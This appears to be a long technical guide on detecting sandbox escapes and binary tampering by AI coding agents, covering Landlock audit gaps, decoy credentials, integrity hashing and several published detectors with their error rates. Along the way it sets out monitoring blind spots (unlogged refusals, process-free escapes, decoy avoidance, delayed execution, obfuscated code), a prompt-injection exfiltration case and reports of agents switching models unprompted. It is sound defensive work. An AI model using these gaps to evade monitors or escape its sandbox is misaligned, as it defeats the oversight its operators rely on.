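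A Landlock sandbox can also block the first step, which is connecting to a Unix socket created by a program outside the sandbox. Landlock has supported this for sockets without a file path since version 6 of its interface, and for sockets with one since version 9. The audit record of a blocked connection includes the kind of restriction that caused it, so a defender can separate these records from the much larger number of failed file writes. An older kernel may allow the connection under the same profile, in which case the audit log will contain no refusal.

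A helper process can open a file and pass the file descriptor to a sandboxed process. Landlock then applies the permissions that the file had when the helper opened it, even if the sandboxed process could not have opened the file itself. A sensor that records only file opens will log the helper but not the sandboxed process that wrote to the file. To identify that process, the sensor must also record writes or the transfer of file descriptors between processes.

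### When no new process appears

An agent can also act on other machines through a network service that its profile allows. For example, it might push a change to an approved code-hosting site, whose build servers then run the new code. The only process this starts on the agent's machine is the command that sends the change, which runs with all its restrictions in place. Whether this is an escape depends on what the user authorized, which can't be determined by comparing process attributes.

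A machine can record an agent's network connections even when the traffic is encrypted. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* explains that eBPF can show where an agent sends traffic but cannot interpret an encrypted request. Tigera sells security software for this purpose, but the limitation is real. Claude Code's network proxy has a similar one, because it checks the requested host's name without decrypting the traffic. Its records show whether a connection went to an approved host or an unknown one, but not whether it was a download or an upload of stolen code, except perhaps through the amount of data.

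A gateway that decrypts traffic can log the actual requests, but it then also handles the private data in them. The remote service's audit log can show which account changed what, and when. The audit log is often better evidence because it records the change itself and is kept on a machine that the agent does not run on.

The remote log is useful only if it distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's. If both use the same access token, every action appears under the user's name. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox keeps the user's GitHub token and issues limited credentials for use inside. Anthropic presents this as a way to control access. A separate credential for each session would also help with detection, because the defender could list every action taken with it and look for any that match no tool call in the harness's log.

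### Which signals deserve the most trust

The following ranking is a judgement based on how each signal works, not on measured error rates.

| Rank | Signal | What it shows | Usual harmless cause |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attribute mismatch | A child lacks a restriction that its sandboxed parent had | Recording error |
| 2 | Access to a decoy | A program reached something that nobody needs | Backup, virus scan or broad file search |
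| 3 | Unexpected outbound connection | Traffic went somewhere outside the profile | New package source or badly configured tool |
| 4 | Known escape tool | A program on a list of suspicious tools ran | Security testing |
| 5 | Refused operation | The sandbox stopped something | Ordinary builds and tests |
| 6 | Shell started by the agent | The agent ran a command | Normal work |

The first place applies only when the parent process was sandboxed. An unrestricted child process of the harness is much weaker evidence until the defender has checked the list of helpers and the approvals.

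The table ranks a connection outside the profile third and the use of a known escape tool fourth, but this order is debatable. The connection ranks higher because a successful one has already had an effect beyond the sandbox, whereas running a tool shows only an attempt. However, a known escape tool rarely runs by accident, so alerts about one may have higher precision. The argument for ranking the connection higher is strongest where the sandbox has no direct route to the network. If programs use the proxy only by convention, a direct connection belongs lower in the table.

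The profile also has to be specific enough to distinguish unexpected connections from expected ones. Landlock's network rules, for instance, restrict ports but not hosts, so they would allow a connection to an unknown server on a permitted port. The defender needs the proxy's list of hosts to recognise that connection as unexpected. NVIDIA's team also recommends allowing name lookups only through designated servers, because an agent could send data out in the lookups. Under that rule, a lookup sent to any other server is also an unexpected connection.

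### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy is a file or credential that has no legitimate use, so any access to it needs an explanation. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, scores escapes in a similar way, by testing whether an agent can retrieve a protected file from the host, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

A read of a decoy file indicates a sandbox failure only if the sandbox should have blocked it. Under Claude Code's default profile, a sandboxed command can read a fake key in a credential folder, so reading that key would not indicate an escape. The defender should put the file where the profile explicitly denies access and run a harmless test command to confirm that the sandbox blocks the read.

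The alert must include the process that opened the decoy file, because backup programs and virus scanners read almost everything, and a user may run a text search across a whole home folder. The sandbox's read rules do not stop Claude Code's built-in file tool, which runs in the harness, so the defender can add a separate permission rule that denies that tool access to the decoy.

Using a decoy credential is stronger evidence than reading one, because a search program might read a fake password but won't try to log in with it. The service that receives the login attempt can raise the alert even if the local sensor has failed or the attempt came through another program, so decoy credentials can also help detect some delegated and process-free escapes. A decoy credential must grant no real access, and each machine should have a different one so that the alert shows which machine the credential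 came from.

A decoy, such as a fake credential, raises an alert only when something accesses it. An agent that goes directly to a real credential, or recognises the decoy and avoids it, triggers no alert. The absence of alerts is therefore very weak evidence that the agent has stayed inside the sandbox.

### Known tools and known attack patterns

Google Cloud offers a detector for agents that run on Agent Engine, its hosting service for AI agents. The detector raises a high-severity finding when a process inside the agent's container runs a program that Google has listed as a suspicious container-escape tool. The finding includes the program's full path, its arguments and the name of the affected agent, so the defender does not have to reconstruct the chain of processes that led to it.

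The finding indicates a possible attempt but does not show that it succeeded. Google instructs investigators to look for other findings from around the same time, then check the agent's settings and logs. Related findings may show that the activity was malicious rather than merely poor practice. Google gives no accuracy figures for the detector.

A detector that relies on a list of known tools seems poorly suited to agents. Coding agents routinely write short scripts for a single task, and a new script won't match anything on the list. An agent may also cause harm with ordinary programs already in the container. The detector is still worth having because it is simple and its alerts are easy to understand, but a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

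Other detectors examine system calls instead of program names. Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues (2025), in *eBPF-PATROL*, describe a monitor for containers and virtual machines. It handles an event in four steps:

1. A probe in the kernel records a selected system call and its arguments.
2. The probe adds the process, the user, the control group and the namespaces.
3. A program outside the kernel compares the event with a set of rules and with the usual activity of that process or container.
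4. If a rule matches, the monitor can refuse the call, kill the process or raise an alert.

eBPF-PATROL's main advantage over an ordinary system-call filter, which cannot read a file path, is that it can inspect a call's arguments. For example, one of its rules blocks containers from opening the file that stores password hashes while leaving other files available.

Ghimire and colleagues tested the monitor on an eight-core server against a remote-control shell, an escape attempt that used a known kernel flaw, an attempt to gain privileges, and reads of sensitive files. The monitor detected and blocked all of them. It also flagged a harmless diagnostic script that used the same debugging call as an attack, which the team fixed by changing the rule.

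The result is weak evidence about new attacks. Ghimire and colleagues chose both the attacks and the rules, and they report a yes or no for each attack instead of a rate over many trials. They acknowledge that there were no other false alarms because of how they designed the rules. The harmless load was mostly server software such as Redis and NGINX, which behaves far more predictably than a coding agent.

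The measured cost was low:

| Workload | Without the monitor | With the monitor | Slowdown | Extra memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Redis database, operations per second | 120,000 | 117,500 | 2.1% | 10 MB |
| NGINX web server, requests per second | 28,000 | 27,300 | 2.5% | 11 MB |
| Sysbench processor test, events per second | 45,000 | 44,200 | 1.8% | 9 MB |

The decision about what to do came an average of 23 microseconds after a call was recorded, and within 41 microseconds in 99 percent of cases. That is fast enough for an alert, but it may be too slow to stop the call. Ghimire and colleagues write that the rules run separately so that the kernel does not have to wait. A call can therefore finish before the decision arrives. They also mention that some actions can run directly in the kernel, which would avoid this problem, but they do not say which tested rules worked that way. A defender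 who needs to block an operation should use the kernel's security hooks, where the decision comes before the operation.

The monitor also depends on an intact kernel, and it does not cover attacks that never make a monitored system call. It would not help much with a process-free escape, where the rules may allow every local call.

### Why refusals and shells are weak signals

A refused operation shows that the boundary held, and ordinary software causes many refusals. In an example from Salaün, a sandboxed shell tries to write to the system's password file, and the audit log records two refusals. The first is incidental and occurs because the shell tried to open the terminal with write access. The second is for the password file.

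According to Salaün, a flood of Landlock refusals means either an attack or a mistake in the profile. For a coding agent, a mistake is usually the likelier explanation, because nobody can predict every file its builds and tests will try to open. A defender can set Landlock to leave particular expected refusals out of the audit log. Salaün advises silencing only specific, known cases of refused capabilities and namespaces, since a broad exclusion would hide the surprising ones. A sandboxed program can use this option to keep its own refused attempts out of the log, but only by adding a layer that denies it the same access.

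The default settings create a larger gap. Landlock logs the requests it refuses from a program that restricted itself, but it stops logging when that process starts a different program, because developers should know what their own program does but can't be expected to know what others do. In an agent's sandbox, a small launcher typically applies the restrictions and then starts a shell. The refusals that interest a defender all come after the shell starts, so the audit log omits them unless the launcher enables logging for them. An empty log could mean that no refusals occurred or that Landlock did not record them.

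When a Landlock sandbox closes, the kernel can report how many requests it refused in total, including those it did not log. A defender can compare this number with the log to see how many refusals are missing. Tracepoints provide the details, since the logging settings don't affect them and they don't drop events when the audit queue is full. The kernel neither records nor counts refusals from certain preliminary permission checks, so these appear in neither source.

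Refusals are most useful as context for other signals. Ten failed writes to a package cache probably mean that the sandbox profile is too strict, but a single refused connection to a container manager's socket deserves more attention. A refusal shortly before an attribute mismatch may show how the escape began. A detector should therefore take into account what the process tried to reach as well as the number of refusals.

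A shell is an even weaker signal for a coding agent, because the harness may start one for every command. One of Ghimire and colleagues' example rules blocks common shells and Python. That may suit a web server, which seldom needs them, but it would stop a coding agent from doing its job. The signal is much stronger for an agent that has no reason to run commands. If an agent only answers customers' questions through a few fixed tools, a single shell justifies an investigation. Tigera suggests blocking new programs entirely for agents that should never start a shell.

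## Signals that the agent's program has been changed

Approval logs and lists of expected helpers come from the harness. If someone alters the harness's program, the harness may start commands without a sandbox or leave entries out of its log. A defender therefore also has to check that the agent binary is still the one the vendor released.

There are three moments at which a check can catch a change:

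| Moment | What goes in | What comes out | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On disk | The installed file and the vendor's signed list of hashes | A match or a mismatch | Changes after the check, and changes made only in memory |
| At load | The file, as the kernel starts or reads it, and a policy | A log entry or a refusal to run the file | Files outside the policy, and later changes in memory |
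| In memory | A running process's code and the file it came from | A list of code pages that differ | Scripts and settings, which the process holds as data |

### Comparing the file with the vendor's release

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short value, and changing a single byte of the file gives a different value. A defender can detect changes to the agent's program by comparing its hash with the original's, but only if the original hash is trustworthy. Vendors provide trustworthy hashes by signing them with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check where they came from.

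Anthropic publishes a manifest for each Claude Code release with the SHA-256 hash of the binary for every platform. Manifests have carried a signature since version 2.1.89. The check has four steps:

1. Import Anthropic's public key and compare its fingerprint with the published one.
2. Download the manifest and its signature.
3. Verify the signature.
4. Hash the installed file and compare the result with the manifest.

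Anthropic also signs the macOS and Windows binaries, but not individual Linux binaries. The operating system can check the signature on macOS and Windows. The Linux package managers apt, dnf and apk verify signatures automatically, but only at installation, so a defender still needs the manifest to detect later changes.

The defender should calculate the hash with a separate tool. Claude Code has commands that print its version and diagnose its installation, but an altered program could print false results. The defender can identify the version without running the program by looking up the hash in the manifests of recent releases.

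Like the sensor's records, the list of expected hashes should be stored on a different machine from the agent. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a record of installed agent files that is stamped using a key kept on the same machine. The stamp reveals accidental damage, but a hostile process under the same user account can read the key and forge a valid stamp.

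A matching hash shows that the file is a genuine release, but it could be an old release with a known flaw. The defender should therefore also check that the version is in an approved range. An organization can set such a range for Claude Code, but Claude Code itself enforces it, so an independent check is still worthwhile.

On macOS and Linux, the native installer places a link called a launcher at `~/.local/bin/claude`, which points to one of several installed versions. Comparing the files in the versions folder with their published hashes won't reveal a launcher that points to some other program, so the defender should also check the launcher's target. A different target isn't necessarily hostile, since Anthropic lets users substitute their own launcher and leaves it in place during updates.

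### What to hash for each kind of agent

| Kind of program | Example | What to hash |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Codex CLI | The executable and any separate libraries it loads |
| Bundled | Claude Code | The executable, which contains the JavaScript runtime and the script |
| Script with a shared interpreter | Gemini CLI | The interpreter, every script file and every installed module |

The installation method does not indicate which row applies. For example, Claude Code is available through npm, the usual installer for Node.js packages, but the npm package downloads the same native binary as the standalone installer and does not run it with the machine's copy of Node.js.

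If someone changes one line of Gemini CLI's JavaScript, the process still runs the same Node.js executable, with the same hash and valid signature. To find the change, the defender has to hash every file in the agent's installation folder and report any that are changed, missing or new. New files matter because Node.js may load an added module in place of the original. The sensor should also record the command line and environment variables, since both can make an interpreter load extra code.

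*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole deployed agent. It compares a list of expected hashes with a list of observed ones, with separate entries for parts such as the system prompt, the tool specification and the runtime's dependencies. An investigator can then see which part changed, whereas a single combined hash would show only that something had.

### How a running program's file is replaced

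Linux normally blocks attempts to open a running program's file for writing. An updater usually writes the new version to a separate file and renames it over the old one. The name now refers to the new file. The old file no longer has a name, but the kernel keeps its contents while a process is using them, so the running agent continues with the old code.

On Linux, `/proc/<process ID>/exe` links to a process's executable. If that file is replaced while the process is running, the path shown by the link ends in "(deleted)". Some detectors treat a process that runs from a deleted file as suspicious, but an ordinary update can leave the same trace.

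When Claude Code is installed through npm, both manual and automatic updates upgrade it in place and delete the previous binary. The update takes effect only when the user next starts the program, so a long session may run from a deleted file for hours.

Claude Code's native installer saves each version as a separate file and points the launcher to the new one. When it cleans up, it keeps the two newest versions and any version that a session on the same machine is using. A session running from a deleted file is therefore more surprising with the native installer than with npm. The exception is when several machines share a home folder, because the installer can't detect sessions on the other machines and may delete the file they are running. Those sessions can then crash, because Claude Code reads parts of its executable from disk while it runs.

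Windows locks a running executable, so an upgrade through WinGet, Microsoft's package manager, may fail until the user closes Claude Code.

An agent written as a script may leave no deleted file when its program is changed. Linux prevents programs from overwriting the running interpreter but not the script, so an editor can change the script in place. The change takes effect when the interpreter next loads that file.

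On Linux, a defender should hash both the file at the installed path and the file the process is running, which can still be read through the process's `/proc` link after it has been deleted. After a normal update during a session, the two hashes differ but both match genuine releases. A defender who hashed only the installed path would wrongly conclude that the running session was already using the new version.

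### An update and a tampering side by side

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code, installed through npm, on a Linux laptop at 9:00. At 10:40, a new file replaces the binary.

| Evidence | Update | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | Uses a deleted file | Uses a deleted file |
| Hash at the installed path | Changed | Changed |
| Published hash | Matches a newer release | Matches no release |
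| Signer | Anthropic signed the manifest that lists the hash | No signed manifest lists the hash |
| Writing process | npm, started by the harness's updater | A script started by one of the agent's tool calls |
| Time | Just after an update check | During a tool call, with no update check |
| Verdict | Record it and close the alert | Isolate the machine and investigate |

The first two rows are identical, so a detector that used only those rows would raise an alert for every update of this kind. The defender can decide most cases by checking the published hash and the signature. On macOS or Windows, the defender can also read the signer from the file.

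The process that wrote the change is weaker evidence, because it descends from the harness whether the change is a genuine update or the agent's own edit. The agent may also run a legitimate upgrade through a shell at the user's request. The time of the change is even weaker evidence, because a genuine update can arrive long after its release date. Claude Code's stable channel is typically about a week behind the newest release, and users who installed it through apt, dnf or apk upgrade by hand.

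A hash that matches no release may just mean that the defender's manifests are out of date or that a download stopped halfway. The investigator should refresh the manifests first. If there is still no match, they should copy both files before ending the session, because the kernel discards the deleted file once no process is using it.

An organization can avoid most of these false alarms by distributing new versions itself. Anthropic provides one setting that stops background updates and another, `DISABLE_UPDATES`, that also blocks manual ones. Any change outside the organization's rollout is then an anomaly. However, developers get security fixes only as fast as the organization distributes them.

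### Checks when the program loads

A file can change after it is checked but before the agent starts. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) addresses this by hashing files as programs use them. Linux IMA's *Linux Integrity Subsystem* lists the subsystem's aims as detecting altered files, comparing files with a stored good value and enforcing the result.

An IMA policy can make the kernel measure or appraise a file. Measuring adds the file's hash to a list. Appraising compares the file with a good value stored alongside it and can block access if they don't match. If the machine has a TPM, a security chip, the kernel also updates a value inside the chip for each new list entry. The Linux-IMA Wiki shows that a defender can recalculate this value from the list, and a mismatch with the chip's value would reveal a later edit to the list.

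Linux kernel documentation gives a default policy that measures every program that runs, every file that a process maps into memory as code, and every file the administrator reads. It appraises only files that belong to the administrator. This has several consequences for agents:

- For an agent installed in a user's home folder, the kernel records the hash but doesn't check it against a good value.
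- If the user starts a script agent by running the interpreter, the kernel measures the interpreter but not the script, because an ordinary user is reading it.
- The policy leaves out files on tmpfs, a filesystem held in memory that many systems use for temporary files. A program the agent compiles and runs there won't appear on the list.

A custom policy can cover more, and Gentoo Wiki's *Integrity Measurement Architecture/Recipes* recommends one because the built-in policies are not very useful on a general-purpose machine. According to IMA documentation, a rule can select files by properties such as their owner or filesystem, but not by path, so a defender can't write a rule for the agent's folder alone. A rule requiring a signature on every program the developer owns would cover the agent but also block each program the agent had just compiled. Measuring those files and checking the agent's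 hash elsewhere is more practical.

IMA also has to detect when a file has changed since it was last measured. A 2011 copy of the Linux-IMA Wiki states that this works only if the filesystem tracks file versions. Defenders should test this detection on their own systems by changing a harmless program and running it again.

fs-verity checks a file's contents each time the kernel reads them from disk. Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes the method. The kernel divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It groups the hashes into blocks, hashes those, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. With SHA-256, each block holds 128 hashes.

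For example, a 200 MiB agent binary has 51,200 blocks. Their hashes fill 400 blocks, the hashes of those fill 4, and the hashes of those 4 fit in one block, whose hash is the root. To check one block of the program, the kernel needs only that block and the three hash blocks above it, and it can stop sooner if it reaches a hash block it has already verified. The whole tree takes up about 1.6 MB. Checking blocks individually suits a program like Claude Code, which reads from its executable throughout a session.

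If a block doesn't match, the read fails. fs-verity also makes the file's contents permanently read-only, but anyone with the usual permissions can still rename, delete or replace the file. A new file at the same path may have no fs-verity protection, or its own valid hash tree with a different root. fs-verity therefore can't detect a replacement by rename unless something else checks the file's digest, which is a hash of the root and details such as the file size. IMA can do this, as can Integrity Policy Enforcement, a Linux security module that can allow only files with a verified signature to run.

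On macOS, a program's code signature covers a hash for each page of its code. The kernel checks pages as it loads them and can kill a process if a page doesn't match its hash. Developer tools can add a valid "ad hoc" signature that doesn't identify a publisher, and programs that an agent compiles on a recent Mac usually have one. So a detector should check that the signer is Anthropic, not just that the signature is valid. Apple's Endpoint Security framework records the signer's identity each time a program starts.

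On Windows, an administrator can use App Control for Business to allow programs by publisher or by hash. A hash rule needs a new entry for every release, while a publisher rule keeps working after an update but also allows old releases. Newly compiled programs usually have no signature, so strict enforcement would interrupt a coding agent's normal work. Audit mode lets programs run and logs the ones the policy would have blocked. If the agent is a script, the policy covers it only if the interpreter calls Windows to check it, so for an agent that runs on Node.js, the defender should confirm that the installed version does this.

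### Code that no longer matches the file

A program can also change after it has loaded. To look for this on Linux, a monitor reads the process's memory map, which lists each region of memory, its permissions and the file it came from. The monitor then compares each region of code with the same part of the file and lists the pages that differ.

The monitor has to compare the program in memory with the file behind the process's `/proc` link. After an update, the installed path holds the new version while the process still runs the old one, so a monitor that uses that path will report differences throughout the program.

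Real differences can also be harmless. Debuggers change code in memory to set breakpoints, and so do uprobes, a Linux tracing feature that security sensors often use to read an agent's traffic before encryption. A defender who installs such a sensor may therefore find altered code pages in every agent process. The monitor needs a list of the locations the sensor changes, and it should report changes anywhere else.

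Comparing code pages works best for a compiled agent. In a bundled or script agent, the JavaScript is data that the runtime reads, so changing it in memory doesn't alter the runtime's code pages. The comparison also misses changes made and undone between two scans.

A related detector looks for memory that has become executable but was not loaded from a file. This is unusual enough to investigate in a compiled program such as Codex, but JavaScript runtimes do it routinely as part of just-in-time compilation. When a function runs often, the runtime translates it into machine code, writes that code to memory and makes it executable. Node.js and Bun both do this, so the detector would flag unmodified copies of Gemini CLI and Claude Code.

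It would also flag many of the test runners and build tools that agents, including Codex, start. The detector therefore has to base its decision on the program that owns the memory, not on the agent at the top of the process tree. On macOS, the defender can check whether a program's signature includes permission for just-in-time compilation. That permission shows that new executable memory is expected, but not whether particular code in it is harmless.

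### New programs inside a container

A container starts from an image, a fixed set of files. Container drift detection flags any program that runs but was not in that image. It works well for a web server, which should keep running the same few programs.

A coding agent causes drift during normal work. To fix a bug in a Rust project, for example, it might install a missing package, compile the project and run the tests. The package's tools and the compiled test program are both new, so each can raise an alert. An automatic update of the agent itself would raise another.

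The result also depends on how the detector recognises a new file. Many container systems store changes in a writable layer on top of the image, and a detector can check whether a program came from that layer. But developers often keep the project in a folder shared with the host, outside the layer, so this check would miss programs compiled there. A detector that compares every program with a list of the image's files would flag them. Neither method flags a new script if its interpreter was already in the image.

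Drift is a better signal when the rule covers only the agent's own files. The defender can build a fixed version of the agent into the image, turn off its updates and make its folder read-only. Any change to the agent binary is then suspicious, even though new programs in the build folder are still expected. Google Cloud's detector for hosted agents looks for known escape tools, so it avoids the drift problem but does not report an altered agent.

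### Documented cases and measured error rates

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a deployed agent altering its own executable without being told to, although one could easily have gone unnoticed or unreported. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification* catalogues the risk and gives the hypothetical example of an agent that rewrites its code to disable logging.

The closest report is by Collins (2026), who writes in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that the testing lab Irregular found agents changing their underlying model without instruction. An agent can switch models without altering its executable, so a file hash might well have stayed the same. A log of settings changes, or of the model service the agent contacted, would be more likely to reveal the switch.

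Some developers build agents to change their own source code. *It Rewrote Itself (2026)*, a developer's account, describes one such agent running in a virtual machine. The agent made two private functions public, wrote 63 lines of tests and committed the change. A second agent, outside the container, ran 236 tests, asked a language model to review the change and merged it. The process took 56 seconds, and nobody edited a file by hand.

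No vendor publishes a hash for a program like this, so the defender needs a different reference, such as the hash of each build that the second agent approved. That approval is only useful if the first agent can't change the tests or the second agent. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) warns that when an agent can edit its own evaluation, an outsider cannot tell an improvement from a manipulated score.

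Agents that rewrite their source code may still be uncommon. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that does so and states that other self-evolving agents change only text files such as skills, which count as self-state. But *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-improving agents are moving from prototypes into deployed systems, so defenders may soon face more programs that change by design.

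There also appear to be no published error rates for detectors of altered agent binaries. Some research on agent integrity does not address such alterations. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks an agent's model, tools and system prompt before the model runs, but does not measure the binary, container or host. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assumes that an attacker cannot modify the harness.

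*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurements, which cover updates to the separate tools that agents use. The paper tests a detector that blocks an update if it changes a file by more than a set amount. The test set contained 20 small edits, 20 updates that added features, and 3 malicious updates.

| Threshold | Malicious updates blocked, of 3 | Legitimate updates blocked, of 40 | Precision |
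|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict (145) | 3 | 22 | 12% |
| Loose (233) | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The strict threshold blocked every update that added a feature. No threshold separated the malicious updates from these feature updates, because two of the malicious ones changed the file less than any new feature did. The exact rates would not carry over to other tools, because there were only three malicious updates and the researchers wrote them all. The overlap in size is more informative, since the size of a change has little to do with whether it is harmful.

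Kan and colleagues also had a language model review the code. The model rejected 98.3 percent of malicious updates when the code was readable, but only 6.7 percent after they obscured it with a commercial protection tool. An agent binary is also hard to read, so a similar review might miss many malicious changes to it.

Running each tool in isolation and monitoring its actions worked better. The monitor raised alerts in all 30 runs of altered tools and in none of the 30 runs of the originals. However, those runs covered only three tasks, and in a separate test the monitor missed an update whose harmful code stayed inactive in the test environment. In another test, with long documents, an audit took 113 seconds on average, which is acceptable for an occasional release but slow for an agent with many tools that update often.

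A published hash would not have solved this problem either, because a malicious update from the real maintainer, or from someone who controls the maintainer's account, can pass every check of its origin. All seven agent frameworks in the study, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, could let a tool keep its earlier permissions after its code had changed. Kan and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact code someone examined, so that any change requires a new review, and limiting what the tool can do when it runs.

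## How signals become alerts and how detectors are tuned

A detector determines whether a signal, such as a refused write, an unrestricted child process or a changed file, leads to an alert. Detectors for agent activity fall into four families.

| Family | Input | Raises an alert when | Main setting to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | One event, with its process and lineage | The event meets a written condition and no exception applies | The exceptions |
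| Sequence novelty | The order of a process's system calls | A short run of calls differs enough from every recorded one | Window length and distance threshold |
| Provenance graphs | Links between processes, files and connections | The pattern of links fits no learned state | How many links to follow from each item |
| Intent matching | The model's responses and the events that follow | The actions don't fit the task | Time window and required confidence |

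### Fixed rules

Hernández and Lo Prete wrote rules for Falco, a tool that compares system events with written conditions. The rules cover four patterns:

- **Installation:** a package manager or download tool starts a process that matches the installer of a known agent. This rule mainly builds an inventory.
- **Outside access to the agent's settings:** a process that doesn't belong to the agent reads or writes the folder that holds the agent's access tokens and configuration.
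- **Sensitive file reads:** one of the agent's processes opens a file such as a stored credential.
- **Safety-control bypass:** someone starts the agent with a command-line option that turns off its permission prompts or sandbox.

Each rule describes an action on the machine, whatever attack caused it. A malicious comment in a source file and a hostile tool server are different attacks, but both may end with the agent reading a private key, and one rule covers both. The bypass rule also raises its alert before the agent has run any commands. However, it matches only explicit options, so it would miss a sandbox turned off in a settings file. Hernández and Lo Prete call the bypass rule a starting point. They tuned all four rules on production workloads but give no false-positive rates.

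A rule for sensitive file reads might look like this in plain pseudocode:

```
WHEN a process opens a file for reading
IF   the process descends from a known agent
AND  the file is on the list of credential files
AND NOT (the program is the genuine ssh, at its usual path,
         AND git started it to push to the company's code server,
         AND the file is the key for that server)
AND NOT (the program is the approved deployment tool,
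         AND the file is the test account's credential)
THEN raise an alert with the file, command line and lineage
```

Git often uses ssh, a program for secure connections, to reach a code server, and ssh reads a private key to prove who the user is, so without the first exception, many ordinary pushes would raise an alert. Analysts can easily understand an alert from a rule like this, but the rule can find only behaviour that its author thought of.

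### Unfamiliar sequences of system calls

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) introduced a method, developed at the University of New Mexico, that needs no description of an attack. It defines a program's normal behaviour by the short sequences of system calls the program makes. The method later became known as STIDE, short for "sequence time-delay embedding".

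Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, explain it with a toy example. Suppose a program normally makes these seven calls, where `mmap` maps a file into memory:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

The detector slides a window of three calls along the list and stores each different sequence. There are five windows, but the last repeats the first, so it stores four:

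1. open, read, mmap
2. read, mmap, mmap
3. mmap, mmap, open
4. mmap, open, read

Later, the program makes the same calls, except that the sixth is `mmap` instead of `read`. Two of the five windows are now unfamiliar: "mmap, open, mmap" and "open, mmap, mmap".

The detector counts the positions at which a new sequence differs from each stored one, and the smallest count is the new sequence's distance. It flags the sequence if that distance is at least a threshold *C*. Both unfamiliar sequences here have a distance of 1, so the detector flags both when *C* = 1 and neither when *C* = 2.

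A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses smaller changes. Once the window is long enough, lengthening it further matters less. Hofmeyr and colleagues tried lengths from 2 to 30 and found that about 6 was sufficient, but used 10 to leave a margin. Only 1,318 sequences of length 10 described the normal behaviour of sendmail, a complex mail program.

They also tested the method on real print jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After training on 700 jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 new jobs, which came to two a day. Training on 1,400 jobs halved the rate. Some of these alarms pointed to real faults, such as a full disk. The team set the threshold just low enough to catch the one printing attack they had, so the test gives little indication of how many other attacks the detector would miss.

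STIDE ignores the arguments of system calls, so it cannot distinguish an agent opening a project's README from one opening a private key. A coding agent also behaves more like a user than like the privileged system programs that Hofmeyr and colleagues chose to monitor. They chose those programs because such programs do a few specific jobs, whereas users do many different things and change their habits.

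### Patterns in a provenance graph

A provenance graph represents processes, files and connections as points and the events between them as links. It can connect actions that are hours apart, which a window of ten system calls cannot do. Han, Pasquier and colleagues (2020), in *UNICORN*, describe a detector that learns the usual patterns in such a graph:

1. It gives each point a label that summarises the point and everything that feeds into it, up to a set number of links away.
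2. It counts how often each label occurs. Older counts gradually lose weight unless they have a causal connection to current activity.
3. After every few thousand new links, it compresses the counts into a list of numbers with a fixed length, called a sketch.
4. During training, it groups similar sketches into states, such as start-up or steady work, and records the order in which they occur.
5. In use, it raises an alert if a new sketch fits neither the current state nor a permitted next one.

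The most important setting is the number of links to follow. With one link, a label might record only that a shell read a script. With three, it might also record that Python had written the script and had received data from a server. In a test on 125 harmless browsing sessions, UNICORN falsely flagged 96 when it followed one link and only 2 when it followed three. But the extra context from following more links can also hide an attack. The interval between sketches matters too. In one experiment, taking a sketch every 3,000 links worked best, while taking one every 500 links detected no attacks.

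The test most relevant to coding agents used a build server, where the attacks resembled the server's normal work. UNICORN detected 96 percent of attacks with 85 percent precision in one scenario, and 80 percent with 75 percent precision in the other. Each test round had as many attacks as harmless runs, so precision would be lower on a real server, where attacks are rare.

UNICORN stops learning once training ends so that an attacker can't gradually teach it to accept an attack, but administrators have to retrain it whenever normal behaviour changes. Its alerts are hard to explain because a sketch doesn't show which event made it unusual. Han and colleagues report that it works best on machines with uniform, well-defined tasks. They say they did not try to solve the harder problem of workstations, where many coding agents run.

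### Comparing actions with the model's response

The methods above use only what happened on the machine. AgentSight also uses what the model asked for. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tool that reads the decrypted messages between the harness and the model and records system events with eBPF. It connects the two in four steps:

1. **Lineage filter:** a program in the kernel tracks new processes and passes on events only from the agent and its descendants.
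2. **Time window:** the tool links a model response to events that follow it closely, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. **Argument matching:** it looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the response in the arguments of later system calls.
4. **Judgement:** a second language model reads the linked events, explains anything suspicious and gives a confidence score.

Suppose the model sends the harness a request to run `tests/login.py`, and 200 milliseconds later a shell starts with that file name in its arguments. Lineage, time and arguments all link the shell to the model's response. If a child process of the test contacts an unfamiliar server 40 seconds later, only lineage links that process to the response. The second model then has to determine whether there was any reason for a login test to make that connection.

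A longer time window would catch more delayed actions but also link more unrelated ones. Bao and colleagues found that AgentSight fails when execution is delayed, which suggests that the current window is too short for some agent work.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on one prompt injection attack. They asked an agent to download and build a C project whose README led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to another server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high-confidence attack score because the agent's actions did not fit the stated goal.

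This shows the method can work, but a model that gave every trace a high score would also have passed. The other two case studies covered an agent stuck in a loop and a team of six agents that slowed one another down. None of the three includes a false-positive rate.

AgentSight added little to task times, an average of 2.9 percent over three runs of each task. The increase was 3.4 percent for studying a repository, 4.9 percent for writing code and 0.4 percent for compiling a project. The second model works separately from the agent, so these figures probably leave out the resources it uses, and its verdict may arrive after the action has finished.

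### Learning the order of tool calls

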